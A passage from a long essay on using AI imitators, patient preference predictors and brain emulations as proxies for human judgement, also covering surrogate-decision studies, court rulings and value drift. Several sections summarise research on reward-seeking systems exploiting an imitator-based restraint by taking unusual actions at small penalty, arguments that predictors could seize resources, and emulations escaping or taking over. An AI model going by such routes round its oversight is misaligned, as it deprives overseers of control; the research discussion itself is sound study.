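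Part of this argument is open to the same objection as the strict model of Marta. Nobody has had the means to take over the world, so the fact that nobody has done it doesn't show what people would do if they could. The claim that almost nobody would choose extinction is stronger because it rests on what people care about and not just on what they have had the chance to do.

Most of Cohen and Hutter's paper rebuts six arguments that imitators would be dangerous. One, taken from a 2008 post by Yudkowsky, is that a good predictor needs a component that decides what to think about. That component would have the goal of predicting accurately, and could best achieve it by seizing control of the world's resources. Cohen and Hutter answer that the component's choices have only ever had visible effects inside the computation. The simplest theory that fits its experience is that they have no effects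 anywhere else, so it would have no reason to try to influence the outside world.

Another argument, from 2023, is that a system able to simulate a human making plans must itself be able to plan, and that this ability would discover that controlling people is useful. Cohen and Hutter distinguish working out a plan from carrying it out. A planning component imitating someone who wants to manufacture computers might work out which emails to send, but nothing happens until something sends them. They also point out that the system has to imitate ordinary human planning, which is decent but a bit lazy.

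The AI researcher David Krueger argues that "achieve this goal as well as possible" is often a simpler rule than "achieve this goal as a human would", so an imitator might learn the simpler rule from occasions when people happened to act optimally. It would then pursue the goal in a new case with inhuman thoroughness. Cohen and Hutter reply that the imitator has to fit all of its data, most of which show ordinary human planning. A model that behaved like a human in most contexts and like a perfect planner in a few special ones would be strangely cumbersome.

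Even if all six rebuttals work, they establish only that imitators are unlikely to cause a catastrophe. People need much more than that from a proxy for a particular person. Humans often take bribes, so an imitator of Marta that accepted $1 million would still be acting like a human. It could be perfectly safe in Cohen and Hutter's sense but wrong about the decision it was consulted on.

### Events that have never happened before

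A draft of Cohen and Hutter's paper circulated before its publication in 2025, and both also worked on what Wyeth describes as a more pessimistic follow-up, *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (Cohen, Bengio and colleagues, 2024). That paper studied a common way of restraining AI systems. Developers train a system by reinforcement learning, rewarding it for good results, but penalise it for actions that a trusted imitator of humans would be unlikely to take. They hope the system will find better ways to act without doing anything a person wouldn't.

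An imitator cannot reliably predict what the person would do in an unfamiliar situation. If its probabilities reflect this uncertainty, it has to give some probability to actions that the person would never take. The reward-seeking system can then choose those actions at a modest penalty.

Cohen and colleagues prove this for an ideal imitator that considers every possible program and weights each one by its length. They take any model of the person and build a second model that behaves identically until some event happens for the first time, and from then on pursues the reward as effectively as possible. The second model is only slightly longer. The extra length, Δ, covers a description of the reward, a description of the event, a target figure for the reward calculation, and a small constant. Since the two models have agreed about everything so far, the record cannot separate them, and altogether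 such models keep at least

2^(−Δ)

of the imitator's total weight. The threshold model of Marta is built in the same way, with the first offer of $1 million as the event.

If the imitator gives an action probability p, a system that is certain to take that action incurs a penalty of log₂(1/p) bits, or about 20 bits when p is one in a million. The system incurs most of this penalty only once, because after the first surprising action the imitator gives much more weight to models that predicted it, and so assigns a higher probability to similar actions.

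More training data helps very little. Cohen and colleagues show that the guarantee does not depend on how long the record is. A longer record leaves fewer simple events that have never happened, which makes Δ larger, but they prove that Δ grows extraordinarily slowly. They compare this to the development of self-driving cars, where developers keep encountering new road conditions even after collecting enormous amounts of data.

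They also tested a real language model, Mixtral-8x7B, which was then close to the state of the art. It tended to give simple behaviours some probability rather than rule them out, and a system they trained with Mixtral as its restraint exploited this. They call the result bad but not catastrophic. The experiment doesn't confirm every step of their theory. In particular, it doesn't show whether the most rewarding behaviour is usually simple enough for the proof to matter in practice.

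The two papers are compatible. Cohen and Hutter call a model with special exceptions cumbersome, and the later proof quantifies this by the number of bits an exception adds, which is small if the triggering event is simple. An imitator acting alone would take a one-in-a-million action about once in a million occasions, but the same small probability becomes dangerous when a second system is searching for that action.

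Cohen and colleagues suggest replacing "don't do anything I wouldn't do" with "don't do anything I mightn't do", using the imitator described in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (2021), which asks for help when it is uncertain. If it were offered $1 million on Marta's behalf, plausible models of her would make different predictions, so it would ask her. Lowering a setting called α makes the imitator more cautious, so it resembles the person more closely but keeps asking questions for longer. The ideal version takes far too much computation to run, so nobody has yet been able to test the proposal properly.

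It also requires someone who can answer, and S is in no state to answer a question about artificial feeding. Marta could say what she would do today but not what she would think after a thousand years of reflection, which is the kind of thing Christiano wanted to learn from a model of a person.

### Copying the mechanism

With an emulation of Marta, no one would have to choose between the strict model and the threshold model. The emulation would process the offer using copies of the parts of her brain that handle greed, fear of prison and loyalty to her colleagues, and together those parts would produce her answer. Wyeth similarly argues that a brain simulation should generalise properly because it uses the same brain on new tasks, though he sets aside the problem of how it would keep learning.

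A copy of a brain can be trusted in a new case only if it is right about the parts that matter in that case. Zanichelli and colleagues found that many settings of a brain model can fit the same recordings, so neural recordings, like past behaviour, can leave open which model is right. Two copies of Marta's brain with different settings for how it responds to rewards might respond alike to every sum up to a month's salary but differently to a sum that would change her life. Both would pass any test that used only everyday choices.

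The builders of an emulation would still have a better chance of finding such a fault than someone who has only Marta's answers. The same neurons take part in many different activities, so a wrong setting could show up in many other parts of her behaviour. Neuroscientists can also study how neurons of a given type respond to much stronger stimulation than they get in daily life, and use the results to correct the model. Someone without access to the mechanism could directly test how Marta responds to an offer of a million dollars only by making her that offer.

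## Whether a correct prediction can stand in for a decision

Suppose a proxy avoids all these difficulties. S's family asks it about artificial feeding, and it correctly predicts that she would refuse. S has still not refused anything, so if her doctors stop the feeding, they will be acting on a forecast. Some philosophers and lawyers think that even a perfect forecast is the wrong kind of basis for that decision.

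### How well relatives predict

When a patient can't make a decision, a surrogate, usually a close relative, makes it for them. In many Western countries, the surrogate should first look for an advance directive, a document in which the patient set out their wishes. If there isn't one, the surrogate should use substituted judgement, which means choosing what the patient would have chosen. A surrogate who knows too little about the patient to do that should choose what is best for the patient. *A mixed methods investigation of end-of-life surrogate decisions among older adults* describes this order. It also reports that in the United States at least 70% of deaths in intensive care result from a decision to withhold or withdraw treatment, and that only about 5% of patients can make such decisions themselves.

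*Paediatric Preference Prediction* points out that substituted judgement combines the question of what the patient would have decided in the present circumstances with the moral claim that others ought to act on the answer, whatever it is. A more accurate predictor helps answer the question but does not support the moral claim.

Researchers can't ask unconscious patients whether a surrogate has guessed correctly, so they use imaginary cases. In one, patients imagine that a major stroke has left them in a coma, on a breathing machine, and unlikely to wake. They say whether they would want doctors to revive them if their heart stopped, and their surrogates separately predict the answer. Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler reviewed 16 such studies in 2006 and summarised them in *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?* (2007). The studies covered 151 scenarios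 and 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, and the surrogates were right about 68% of the time. Surrogates the patients had chosen did no better than those the law would have assigned, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand didn't help.

Shalowitz and colleagues suspect that surrogates predict less accurately in real cases, when they are grieving and under stress. Many may not be trying to predict what the patient would choose. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* cites a study in which 78% of surrogates paid more attention to the patient's well-being than to the patient's preferences.

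High agreement can also hide a failure to notice the unusual patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers*, a study of imaginary strokes, asked 200 patients whether they would want a clot-dissolving drug. Surrogates predicted the answer correctly 96% of the time, but 195 of the patients wanted the drug. Of the five who didn't, only one had a surrogate who knew it. Since 97.5% of the patients and 97.5% of the surrogates said yes, they would have agreed about 95.1% of the time by chance. The fraction of the way from chance agreement to perfect agreement was only

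(0.960 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18

### Predictors for patients

Shalowitz and colleagues compared surrogates with a rule based on opinion polls of Americans that uses no information about the individual. It predicts that patients want life-saving treatment if they have at least a 1% chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate afterwards, and that otherwise they don't. In the scenarios it covered, the rule was right 78.5% of the time and the surrogates 78.4%. These scenarios were probably easier than most, which would explain why the surrogates did better than 68%.

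The rule's mistakes always affect the same people. In one of the polls it is based on, 75% of 1,311 adults said they would not want to be kept alive in a coma with no chance of recovery. Presumably many of the others would want to be, and the rule is wrong about all of them.

In 2014 the bioethicists Annette Rid and David Wendler proposed a more refined version, the patient preference predictor. As *From inferring preferences to enabling choice* describes it, researchers would ask many people about their background, health, values and experiences, and what treatment they would want in various medical situations. A statistical model would then estimate the chance that a patient with given characteristics would want a given treatment. Earp and colleagues' language model trained on S's writing would be a personalised version of this predictor.

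*Machine Learning-Based Patient Preference Prediction* (2025) tested a machine-learning version of Rid and Wendler's idea, using survey data from 1,811 people in Switzerland to predict whether each would want resuscitation if their heart stopped. One model used only demographic facts, another used information a hospital would probably have on file, and a third added details of the person's own preferences. All three were more accurate than the people's partners. The highest accuracy was 70.6%, which is close to what surrogates usually achieve.

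Nobody seems to have published a similar test of a language model against real patients' choices. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2026) say in *The Enduring Promise of Personalising Patient Preference Prediction* that they are still working on a prototype. They are encouraged by Park and colleagues' interview-based twins, and suggest that 85% accuracy would be much better than most surrogates manage. But the twins' accuracy was 85% of the rate at which people matched their own earlier answers to general survey questions, so it isn't comparable with the surrogates' 68%.

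*The Value Sensitivity Gap* (2026) tests the simpler ability to take a stated preference into account. It gave four language models medical cases in which the patient stated a preference, such as caring more about quality of life than about its length, and asked them to recommend a treatment and rate how aggressive it was. A predictor for S would have to work out a preference that she never stated.

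Attitudes to such tools vary. *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors* notes that patients strongly supported them in earlier research. It also reports interviews with 26 experienced surrogates, 21 of whom supported the idea. The other five said they would not use one because they had based their decisions on what was best for the patient. Many wanted surrogates to make the final decision, and some feared that hospitals would use the predictions to deny people expensive care. German anaesthetists and internists were more hesitant, according to a study that Earp and colleagues cite. They worried that nobody could explain the predictions and that care would become less individual, though they also thought a predictor might be less biased and save time.

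### Matching the choice without the reasons

Starke and Jox (2024), who both later helped build the Swiss predictor, argue in *Potentially Perilous Preference Parrots* that even an accurate predictor would not respect a patient's autonomy, the right to govern one's own life. A prediction can be right by chance, but they hold that respecting autonomy requires someone to understand the patient's reasons and apply them to the case. They think only another autonomous agent, a person with consciousness and free will, can fully do this. They don't think leaving the final decision to a relative would solve the problem, because they doubt that relatives would feel able to overrule a predictor known to be more accurate than themselves.

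Suppose two methods both predict that S would refuse feeding. One relies on how most women of her age and education would choose, and the other on a letter she wrote after her grandmother's long illness, in which she said she could not bear to depend on others like that. The letter seems a much better basis for the decision. This is partly for a practical reason: as with Ana and the rebate, knowing someone's reasons helps to predict when they would change their answer. But this practical advantage would disappear if the statistical method also predicted every such change correctly. Anyone who still preferred the letter would have to hold that reasons matter for their own sake.

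Earp and colleagues reply that human surrogates also only predict, and don't do it very well. If relatives usually understood the patient's reasons, one would expect them to be right more often. Earp and colleagues also doubt that understanding is necessary. If a family knows that a man would want no treatment in a coma with less than a 25% chance of full mental recovery, they can respect this wish without knowing why he has it. And some patients have no relatives who could offer such understanding.

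This is a good answer to people who object that predictors lack understanding but trust relatives to have it, though it doesn't address Starke and Jox's point about agents. A daughter who guesses wrongly about her father has at least tried to see the matter as he would, and she will have to live with the decision. Researchers could ask patients whether they value that more than a correct guess.

Earp and colleagues add that a language model could produce reasons as well as predictions. It might cite a 1990 email in which a patient named John told a friend, whose father had lost the ability to communicate after a stroke, that he would never want to be kept alive in such a state. John's family could read the email and judge how much weight it deserves. The email would be relevant evidence even if the model had reached its prediction some other way.

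*P4s Are Either Unhelpful or Unnecessary* (Marchegiani, 2026) uses examples like this to argue against the personalised predictor. If John left an email that bears on the question, people can read it directly, with more of its context than the model would preserve. If he left nothing relevant, the model will produce something plausible that at best reflects what people like him tend to want. This argument leaves out patients who left hundreds of slightly relevant remarks, none of which would settle the question alone. A model might combine these better than a tired relative could. It would still need testing on patients with similar records, because otherwise nobody could tell whether it had combined weak clues well or invented a plausible answer.

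Annoni (2024), in *It is not about autonomy*, argues that respecting autonomy requires the person's own decision, not just delivery of the "right" treatment. If acting on presumed wishes were enough, he argues, a doctor could secretly give a fully competent patient a placebo and still respect her autonomy, provided she would have approved. Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues (2025), in *Respecting formerly autonomous persons*, reply that respect for autonomy comes in degrees and depends on what is possible. The doctor can ask the competent patient, so her actual choice has priority, but nobody can ask S, and following S's values respects her former autonomy more than ignoring them would. They point out that doctors already treat unconscious people in emergencies without asking them, and few ethicists think this violates their autonomy.

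Both sides see some value in a personalised predictor. Annoni thinks it could honour a patient's identity or ease the burden on relatives. The disagreement would matter most if S's predicted refusal conflicted with something else, such as her parents' religious objections. A competent patient's refusal normally settles the question, and a predicted refusal should arguably have some of the same authority if it expresses S's former autonomy. If it only honours her identity, it seems more like one consideration among several.

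None of them could check the prediction in S's own case. If she dies, nobody can ask her. Earp and colleagues note that if she recovers, the illness may have changed what she wants.

### What a court owes the losing side

Legal scholars are having a similar argument about machines that would decide court cases. In *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster*, Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) objects to such a machine even if it is perfectly accurate. He imagines a "syntax monster" in a world where patterns in existing texts determine every future text. The monster can work out from the papers in a case, word for word, what a human judge would have written. Suppose it rules that Tom must pay Chris ten shillings, and Tom asks why. The true explanation is that certain arrangements of letters in earlier documents go together with certain arrangements in rulings, which doesn't give Tom a reason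 why he ought to pay.

He sees no such problem with using the monster to forecast markets, because people expect an economist's forecast to rest on correlations. A newspaper could even print the monster's version of a critic's review. A court's ruling is different because it tells someone what they must do, and that person can demand grounds for it.

The monster's ruling would contain legal arguments, since it would match the human judge's ruling exactly. The legal scholar Eugene Volokh thinks persuasive arguments are enough. Ebrahimi Afrouzi answers that these arguments played no part in producing the decision. He thinks this matters because the law often allows several outcomes, and part of what makes one of them right is that a judge reached it through a defensible process, by deciding on the basis of reasons. Even a judge who mechanically applies a bad rule meets his standard, because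 a rule is at least the sort of thing that could justify a ruling.

He admits that juries are a difficulty, since they deliver verdicts without giving reasons. He suggests that each juror may still have reasons for their own vote, but isn't sure this fully answers the objection.

Cox (2026), in *Hardwiring Hercules?*, doubts that even conscientious judges give the explanations that people demand of machines. A judge who is unsure what she ought to do, for example, might think one reading of a law slightly more likely to be correct but choose the other because it would do less harm if it were wrong. If her written opinion only defends the reading she chose, it omits her actual reason for choosing it. This is an objection to requiring that a judge's published reasons match her actual ones. It is a weaker objection to Ebrahimi Afrouzi's view, because avoiding the more harmful mistake is still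 a reason of the right kind.

### An emulation of the judge

Ebrahimi Afrouzi's argument is about systems that work from statistical correlations, and he sets aside artificial minds that can think for themselves. An emulation of the judge does not seem to fit his description of a predictor. It would read Tom's and Chris's papers, remember the rule about debts, and conclude that Tom must pay because the rule requires it. If Tom asked why, it could cite the rule that actually led it to the ruling.

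One possible objection is that an emulation only does arithmetic, which can't justify a ruling. Ebrahimi Afrouzi considers a similar objection to human judges, whose neurons don't justify anything either. He replies that it confuses two levels of description, because a judge's justification belongs to her conscious reasoning and not to her neurons. An emulation's defenders could say the same about the arithmetic, but he might disagree, since he holds that an algorithm reduces to the activity of its circuits in a way that human thought does not reduce to that of neurons. His emphasis on conscious reasoning would also make it important whether the emulation was conscious, which its rulings alone could not show.

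A harder case is another of his characters, a Martian borrowed from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who predicts rulings by calculating the movements of every particle in the universe. He says the Martian's rulings have no legal grounds either, because they rest on physics. But a calculation this detailed would follow the judge's brain through every step of her reasoning, so it would seem to contain an emulation of her. The Martian is forecasting what she would have decided, but if the emulated judge has a mind, she is deciding the case. Tom could then receive grounds for the ruling from her, though not from the Martian.

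He could still object that nobody had appointed the emulation. A retired judge who read the papers and reasoned perfectly couldn't order him to pay either. A legislature could remove this obstacle by giving the emulation a judge's powers, but the syntax monster would still have no reasons for its decisions even if it were given the same powers.

An emulation of S would similarly reason from her memories and fears, so it would meet Starke and Jox's demand that someone apply her reasons. Whether it was also an autonomous agent would depend on whether it had consciousness and free will. Annoni has a stricter requirement, that the decision be the patient's own. The emulation would meet it only if it were S. If it were someone else, it would be a surrogate, though one that understood her far better than her husband or parents do.

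### Telling people what they will decide

Unlike S, a healthy person can review a prediction of their own choices. Earp and colleagues report a suggestion that a personalised predictor could fill in an advance directive while a person is still well, and that the person would then correct and approve it. The approved directive would be the person's own decision, which would avoid most objections about autonomy. However, reading the prediction might change what they decide.

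In the extreme case, no announced prediction can be true. Suppose Ana has resolved to do the opposite of whatever anyone predicts about her vote on the groundwater charge. If a forecaster tells her she will vote yes, she votes no, and vice versa. Even a perfect emulation of Ana wouldn't help. Its operators could try both announcements on the copy and find out what Ana would do after each. They could then tell her "yes" and write the correct answer, "no", in a sealed envelope, but they could not tell her the correct answer without making it false.

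Announcing a probability can get around this. Let p be the announced probability that Ana will vote yes, and let f(p) be her actual chance of voting yes once she has heard it. Suppose f is continuous, which means that her chance never jumps when the announced number changes slightly. Then at least one announcement is true:

1. Let g(p) = f(p) − p, which is continuous because f is.
2. Since f(p) always lies between 0 and 1, g(0) = f(0) ≥ 0 and g(1) = f(1) − 1 ≤ 0.
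3. A continuous function that starts at or above zero and ends at or below zero must equal zero somewhere, so for some p, f(p) = p.

Suppose Ana has a 70% chance of voting yes if she hears no prediction, but she is mildly contrary, so hearing a forecast of p changes her chance to f(p) = 0.8 − 0.6p. If the forecaster announces 70%, her chance falls to 38% and the announcement is false. An announcement of 50% would be true, since 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5, but it would give her very little information and would differ from the 70% chance she had before the forecaster spoke.

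The proof doesn't apply to the fully resolved Ana because her response jumps. She might vote yes whenever the announced probability is 50% or less and no whenever it is higher. Her chance of voting yes is then always 100% or 0%, and never equals the announced probability.

Suggestible people cause the opposite problem. If Ana's chance of voting yes always became whatever the forecaster announced, then f(p) = p and every announcement would be true. The forecaster would have a perfect record without having learned anything about how she would have voted without the announcement. Similarly, if a patient would sign any directive the predictor drafted, her signature is poor evidence that the draft was accurate. Researchers could measure this influence by randomly giving some volunteers a draft based on their own data and others a draft based on somebody else's, then comparing how often each group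 made corrections. They would have to tell the volunteers afterwards and discard the false drafts.

Even a correct prediction doesn't make the decision for the person who hears it. Suppose a judge learns from a model that there is a 93% chance she will rule for Chris. She can't give this as her reason for the ruling, because the prediction is about what she will do, not what Tom owes. She still has to consider the debt to reach a ruling.

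Relatives would also hear the predictions and might find them hard to resist, even if using the predictor was optional. Earp and colleagues accept that this is a real risk, which a reviewer of their paper raised. They recommend starting with small, controlled studies that measure, among other things, how much pressure relatives feel to follow the predictions.

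## How a copy could come to disagree with its original

A perfect copy of a person starts to differ from the original as soon as the two have different experiences. This would hardly matter over an afternoon, but in Christiano's 2012 proposal the copy has to think for a very long time before its verdict becomes an AI's goal.

The simulated person has a computer of almost unlimited power and as much time as they need, which *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* describes as centuries of reflection on the nature of the good. They could use the computer to test ideas, or to simulate other people for company and advice. Their verdict is a utility function, a rule that scores every possible outcome, and the AI tries to bring about outcomes with high scores.

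Suppose the builders choose Ana, and the scan is flawless. At first the simulated Ana has all of the real Ana's memories, convictions and doubts. Five hundred years later, her verdict counts the suffering of wild animals as heavily as the suffering of people. The real Ana finds this absurd. Several things could have led the copy to this view, some of them unrelated to the quality of her arguments.

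### A copy with its own interests

The simulated Ana would know that she was a copy and that her verdict on animals would decide what a powerful AI does. The real Ana's opinions about animals have affected, at most, what she eats. People may think differently when so much depends on their answer, so the two could disagree on the first day. The builders could try to hide the truth by giving the copy an imitation of Ana's house and telling her she was answering a survey. But she would almost certainly notice something odd while using an almost unlimited computer for centuries, and once she found out, she might stop believing anything else they had told her.

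Ana's copy would also have something to gain or lose. *3. Uploading*, an essay on LessWrong, argues that uploads would keep ordinary human desires, resent being treated as slaves, and compete with living people and with each other. It proposes that an upload should inherit its original's vote, or share it if the original is still alive. Under that rule, Ana, who drinks the water, and her copy, who doesn't, would share one vote on the next groundwater charge.

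Some of the conflict comes from the word "I". Ana wants to go on living in her house, and the copy wakes up with a wish in the same words, but "I" now refers to the copy. Philosophers call values like this indexical, because they refer to a particular person, place or time. Wyeth says that it must be possible to re-centre a person's values on the emulation, and that this can fail when the values are highly indexical. A wish for fewer people to die of malaria should survive copying more easily, because it doesn't refer to the person who has it.

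These interests could affect the verdict even if the copy is honest. After living as software for 500 years, the copy might give a high score to futures in which simulated people have rights and plenty of computing power. The real Ana may never have thought about whether simulated people should have these things.

### How much an upload would care about its original

Wyeth hopes that affection would keep such conflicts small. In *Alignment as uploading with more steps*, he claims that a typical emulation cares at least a little about its original ("weak upload sufficiency"). He expects that if an emulation of a psychologically normal person gained control of the world, it would protect the original and try to stop any more advanced successor from harming her. He also claims that an emulation and its original can want almost exactly the same things ("strong upload sufficiency"). The emulation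 could even act purely as an agent for what the original wanted before the upload, when she cared only about her own well-being.

He is confident of the weak claim and thinks the strong one is approximately true of some people but not others. Much of his case comes from imagining himself as an upload. He says he cares roughly equally about future versions of himself whether they run on a brain or a computer, and that he would feel sentimental about his original.

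He allows for exceptions. Torture could probably turn almost any emulation against its original, and an emulation forced to work constantly for no reward might try to escape and take over the original's life. Someone could also break the bond by running the emulation 10,000 times faster than everything around it until it went insane. He thinks even a well-treated emulation would tend to drift from its original. It would have to keep studying her to know what she wanted, and he suspects that near-perfect agreement would eventually decay into the weak kind of caring, or something worse.

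One commenter on the post thought a copy would soon disagree with its original, because the commenter's own values had changed in ten years and a copy would run much faster. Wyeth replied that people usually endorse the way their values change. The commenter suspected that this is mostly because people judge the change by their new values, and guessed that only about 10% of the apparent agreement comes from an earlier self who would have welcomed the change. The commenter could easily imagine being horrified by their future self after hundreds of years.

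The commenter said that a five-year-old would probably want an adult to spend much more money on sweets and toys. Wyeth answered that minds become a lot more stable once they mature. The commenter accepted that preferences settle with age but still expected them to change over decades.

Another commenter objected that a faithful upload of a ruthless person would be ruthless too. Wyeth proposed uploading many people, who could restrain the dangerous ones as people do now. The commenter's objection concerns the choice of original, so it would apply even if the copy never drifted.

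Weak upload sufficiency would not be enough for someone who wants a proxy for Ana's judgement, because a copy could love Ana and still disagree with her, as a man can love his sister and vote against her. Affection isn't strictly necessary either, since a copy that resented Ana could still report truthfully what she would think. The strong claim is more useful, but it mainly concerns what the copy wants to do. Even a devoted copy doing its best may represent Ana badly if it no longer remembers why she cared more about people than animals.

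### Fast, alone and in one room

At 10,000 times normal speed, the copy would live through about nine years while the real Ana slept for eight hours. If a friend took ten seconds to answer a message, the copy would wait almost 28 hours for the reply. She would be very lonely even if her operators gave her unlimited contact with living people.

Christiano's imagined thinker could avoid this by simulating companions who run at the same speed. But if Ana did the same, she would be choosing who influences her. People she already found sensible would be less likely to challenge her, and copies of herself would share her blind spots.

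The builders also have to choose the conditions inside the simulation. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* uses hunger as an example. Its writer is less generous and thinks less clearly when hungry, which is a reason to leave hunger out. But knowing what hunger feels like may be part of what makes people care about others who suffer, so leaving it out could make the copy less compassionate. The writer thinks best while walking or lying face down on a couch, and other people will have their own habits. The post argues that every such choice is an ethical one because it could change the verdict, and that few people have useful intuitions about questions like how long to run the simulation.

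A choice that barely changes the copy's thinking in a day could change it greatly over centuries. If comfort makes her slightly less concerned about pain each year, she may forget that she ever felt differently.

### What she reads, and when

The simulated Ana can't read everything at once, so she or the builders must choose an order. That order can change her conclusions, because what she reads first affects what she looks for next, which writers she trusts, and what she counts as a good argument. An ideal reasoner who starts with fixed probabilities, forgets nothing and updates by Bayes' rule would reach the same conclusion from the same evidence in any order, because multiplying the same numbers in a different order gives the same product.

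Two copies that read the same two works in different orders may draw opposite lessons from them. Suppose the works are a book arguing that only pleasure and pain matter and a history of attempts to rebuild society on a single principle. A copy that starts with the book may read the history as a list of practical mistakes, while one that starts with the history may see the book as another such attempt.

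In *On the limits of idealized values*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith imagines a novel that contains no false statements or logical errors but regularly turns its readers into egoists, people who care only about themselves. An altruist learns that it would have the same effect on her. Before reading it, she may think of it as a form of brainwashing, but afterwards she would say that it had shown her a better way to live. In another example, people enter machines that produce intense bliss and come out believing that time in the machines is the highest good. The machines reward the brain in the same way as travel or romantic love, but much more strongly. If Ana's copy read and tried everything, she would eventually meet such influences. If she avoided some, she would be deciding in advance which changes to allow.

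With enough computing power, the copy might also enlarge her own mind. Carlsmith imagines a version of himself, "galaxy Joe", with a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe's ideal world is full of light bouncing between tiny mirrored machines, which compute something he can't explain to the original Joe. He says it is a bit like happiness, then compares it to abstract jazz. He insists that choosing a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. The original Joe has no obvious way to tell whether this enlarged version of himself has discovered something wonderful or gone wrong.

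### Old minds and selected copies

The simulated Ana's brain would have to hold several times as many years of memories as any human brain has. She could keep a diary, but reading that she once loved her street is different from remembering it. Her habits of thought could also become more rigid, with a method that worked for her first hundred questions becoming the obvious way to approach the next thousand.

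The economist Robin Hanson considers this kind of ageing in *The Age of Em* (2016), a book about an economy run by brain emulations, or "ems". An em's hardware can be replaced when it wears out, but Hanson expects its mind to grow less flexible with experience, just as old software becomes harder to modify after years of changes. He guesses that ems would become uncompetitive after a century or two of subjective experience and retire, often to run at slower speeds. Younger copies would take over their work.

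Nobody knows whether Hanson is right. Old people tend to find new kinds of problem harder, but their brains have also suffered physical damage, which builders could spare an emulation. Builders could not prevent the effects of learning without stopping the emulation from learning. Hanson's estimate also concerns ems doing paid work, where rivals would expose any loss of flexibility, whereas Ana's copy has no rivals and might become rigid without anyone noticing.

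In Hanson's economy, copies of a few hundred unusually productive people make up most of the population, because employers keep copying the workers they like best. This selection can shift a group's views even if no individual changes. Suppose Ana's operators run a thousand copies, keep the ten that seem most thoughtful, and copy those again. If the operators find calm people more thoughtful than angry ones, the later generations will be calmer than Ana was. They may then not reach a moral conclusion that she could have reached only through anger.

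### A simple model of drift

Some causes of change make copies diverge from one another, while others shift all of them in the same direction. A toy model illustrates the difference, though nobody has measured its quantities for a real person and few moral views fit on a single scale.

Let x be the weight that a copy of Ana gives to animal suffering, measured so that her view at the time of the scan is 0. At each step, the copy's view becomes

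x(t+1) = a·x(t) + noise

The noise averages zero and has variance s². Variance is the average squared distance from the mean, and its square root, the standard deviation, is a typical distance. The number a is the share of any departure from the original view that lasts until the next step. If a = 1, every change persists, and only later noise can offset it. If a = 0.9, a tenth of the departure fades at each step as Ana's old convictions return.

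Now run two copies with independent noise. The gap between them follows the same rule, but its noise has variance 2s², because the variances of independent quantities add up when one is subtracted from the other. If V is the variance of the gap, then

V(t+1) = a²·V(t) + 2s²

The copies start out identical, so V begins at 0. When a = 1, it grows by 2s² at each step and reaches 2s²t after t steps. When a is below 1, it rises until the fading balances the new noise. At that point V = a²V + 2s², which gives

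V = 2s² / (1 − a²)

With s = 1 and a = 1, the typical gap after 100 steps is √200, or about 14, and it keeps growing. With a = 0.9, it levels off near 3.2. If a is above 1, perhaps because each new conviction makes a copy look for more reasons to go further, small differences compound. With a = 1.1, the typical gap after 100 steps is more than 40,000.

Two copies can differ in this way without either being faulty, because different chance events would have affected the real Ana too. Even with a perfect scan, we should expect a copy's verdict to match hers no more closely than it matches another copy's.

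A push that affects every copy has a different result. Suppose life in the room raises x by 1 at each step, on top of the noise. With a = 0.9, the copies' average view climbs towards

1 / (1 − 0.9) = 10

but the typical gap between them is still 3.2. An operator who ran a thousand copies would find that their verdicts roughly agreed, and might take this as a sign that they were reliable, even though all of them had moved a long way from Ana's starting view. Comparing copies with each other can't detect this shift. (Whether the shift is a mistake or an improvement is a separate question.)

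Small random differences between runs could lead copies of the same emulation to different verdicts. A single extra spike soon changes a brain's whole pattern of activity, and different thoughts can lead the copies to read different books. A computer can remove this variation by using the same random numbers in every run. Someone who wants a mathematical definition to pick out exactly one verdict has to do this or specify how to combine the runs. The verdict would then be repeatable, but another equally reasonable set of random numbers might have led to a different verdict.

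### Stopping at the wrong place

The model with a = 0.9 has a single resting point, and every copy tends to return to it. A real mind might have many. *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* pictures the possible utility functions as a landscape, with the best one at the top of the highest hill. If that hill shone like a beacon, copies that stopped on lower hills would eventually notice it and move on, so what they read first wouldn't matter much. According to the post, this is possible but too uncertain to bet the future on. Without such a beacon, copies may settle permanently on different hills.

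*An overall schema for the friendly AI problems* gives a reason to expect thinkers to settle too early. It considers someone who wants both to preserve human cultures and to protect individual freedom. Balancing the two is difficult, and abandoning one of them makes everything easier. Once someone has dropped a value, they have little reason to bring it back. A mistake at any stage can therefore become permanent, and a long deliberation leaves time for many mistakes. If Ana's copy had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year of wrongly dropping something she cared about, the chance of at least one such loss in 500 years would be

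1 − 0.999^500 ≈ 39%

Any plan that lets the copy think until her views stop changing has a problem, because they might stop changing either because she has considered everything or because she no longer cares about the considerations that would have troubled her. One alternative, described in *implementing our considered judgment*, is to use many periods of thought that each last only a few days.

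### How much people's values change in one lifetime

Changes in the values of living adults give some indication of how large the noise is and how much of it lasts. *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data* (2020), by Kevin Kiley and Stephen Vaisey, analysed 183 questions from the General Social Survey, which had interviewed the same Americans three times at two-year intervals. If people really change their minds, their third answer should be closer to their second than to their first. If they have settled views but waver in their answers, the first answer should predict the third about as well as the second does. Answers to most questions fitted the second pattern better. The clearest lasting changes were in some public behaviour and in views on prominent issues such as gay rights.

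This suggests that many everyday changes of opinion fade. But four years is too short to show whether a slower drift has any limit. Suppose each step in the model is a year and s = 1. After four years, the typical gap between two copies is 2.83 if a = 1 and 2.79 if a = 0.99, a difference too small for any survey to detect reliably. After 500 years, the typical gap is 32 if a = 1 and 10 if a = 0.99.

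A much longer study followed women who attended Bennington College in Vermont in the 1930s. Most came from well-off, conservative families, and many of their teachers were liberals. The psychologist Theodore Newcomb found that in the 1936 presidential election, 62% of first-year students favoured the Republican candidate, compared with about 15% of third- and fourth-year students. Researchers contacted former students again around 1960 and in 1984. *Political Attitudes over the Life Span* (Alwin, Cohen and Newcomb, 1991) reports that most of the women had kept the broadly liberal outlook they acquired at college.

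The study had no random assignment, and the Depression was changing politics outside the college too. Still, it is a good example of a lasting shift across a whole group. The women's views probably lasted partly because many chose friends and husbands who shared their politics. Ana's copy would be more like a new student than a settled graduate, because she would lose her old surroundings on the first day.

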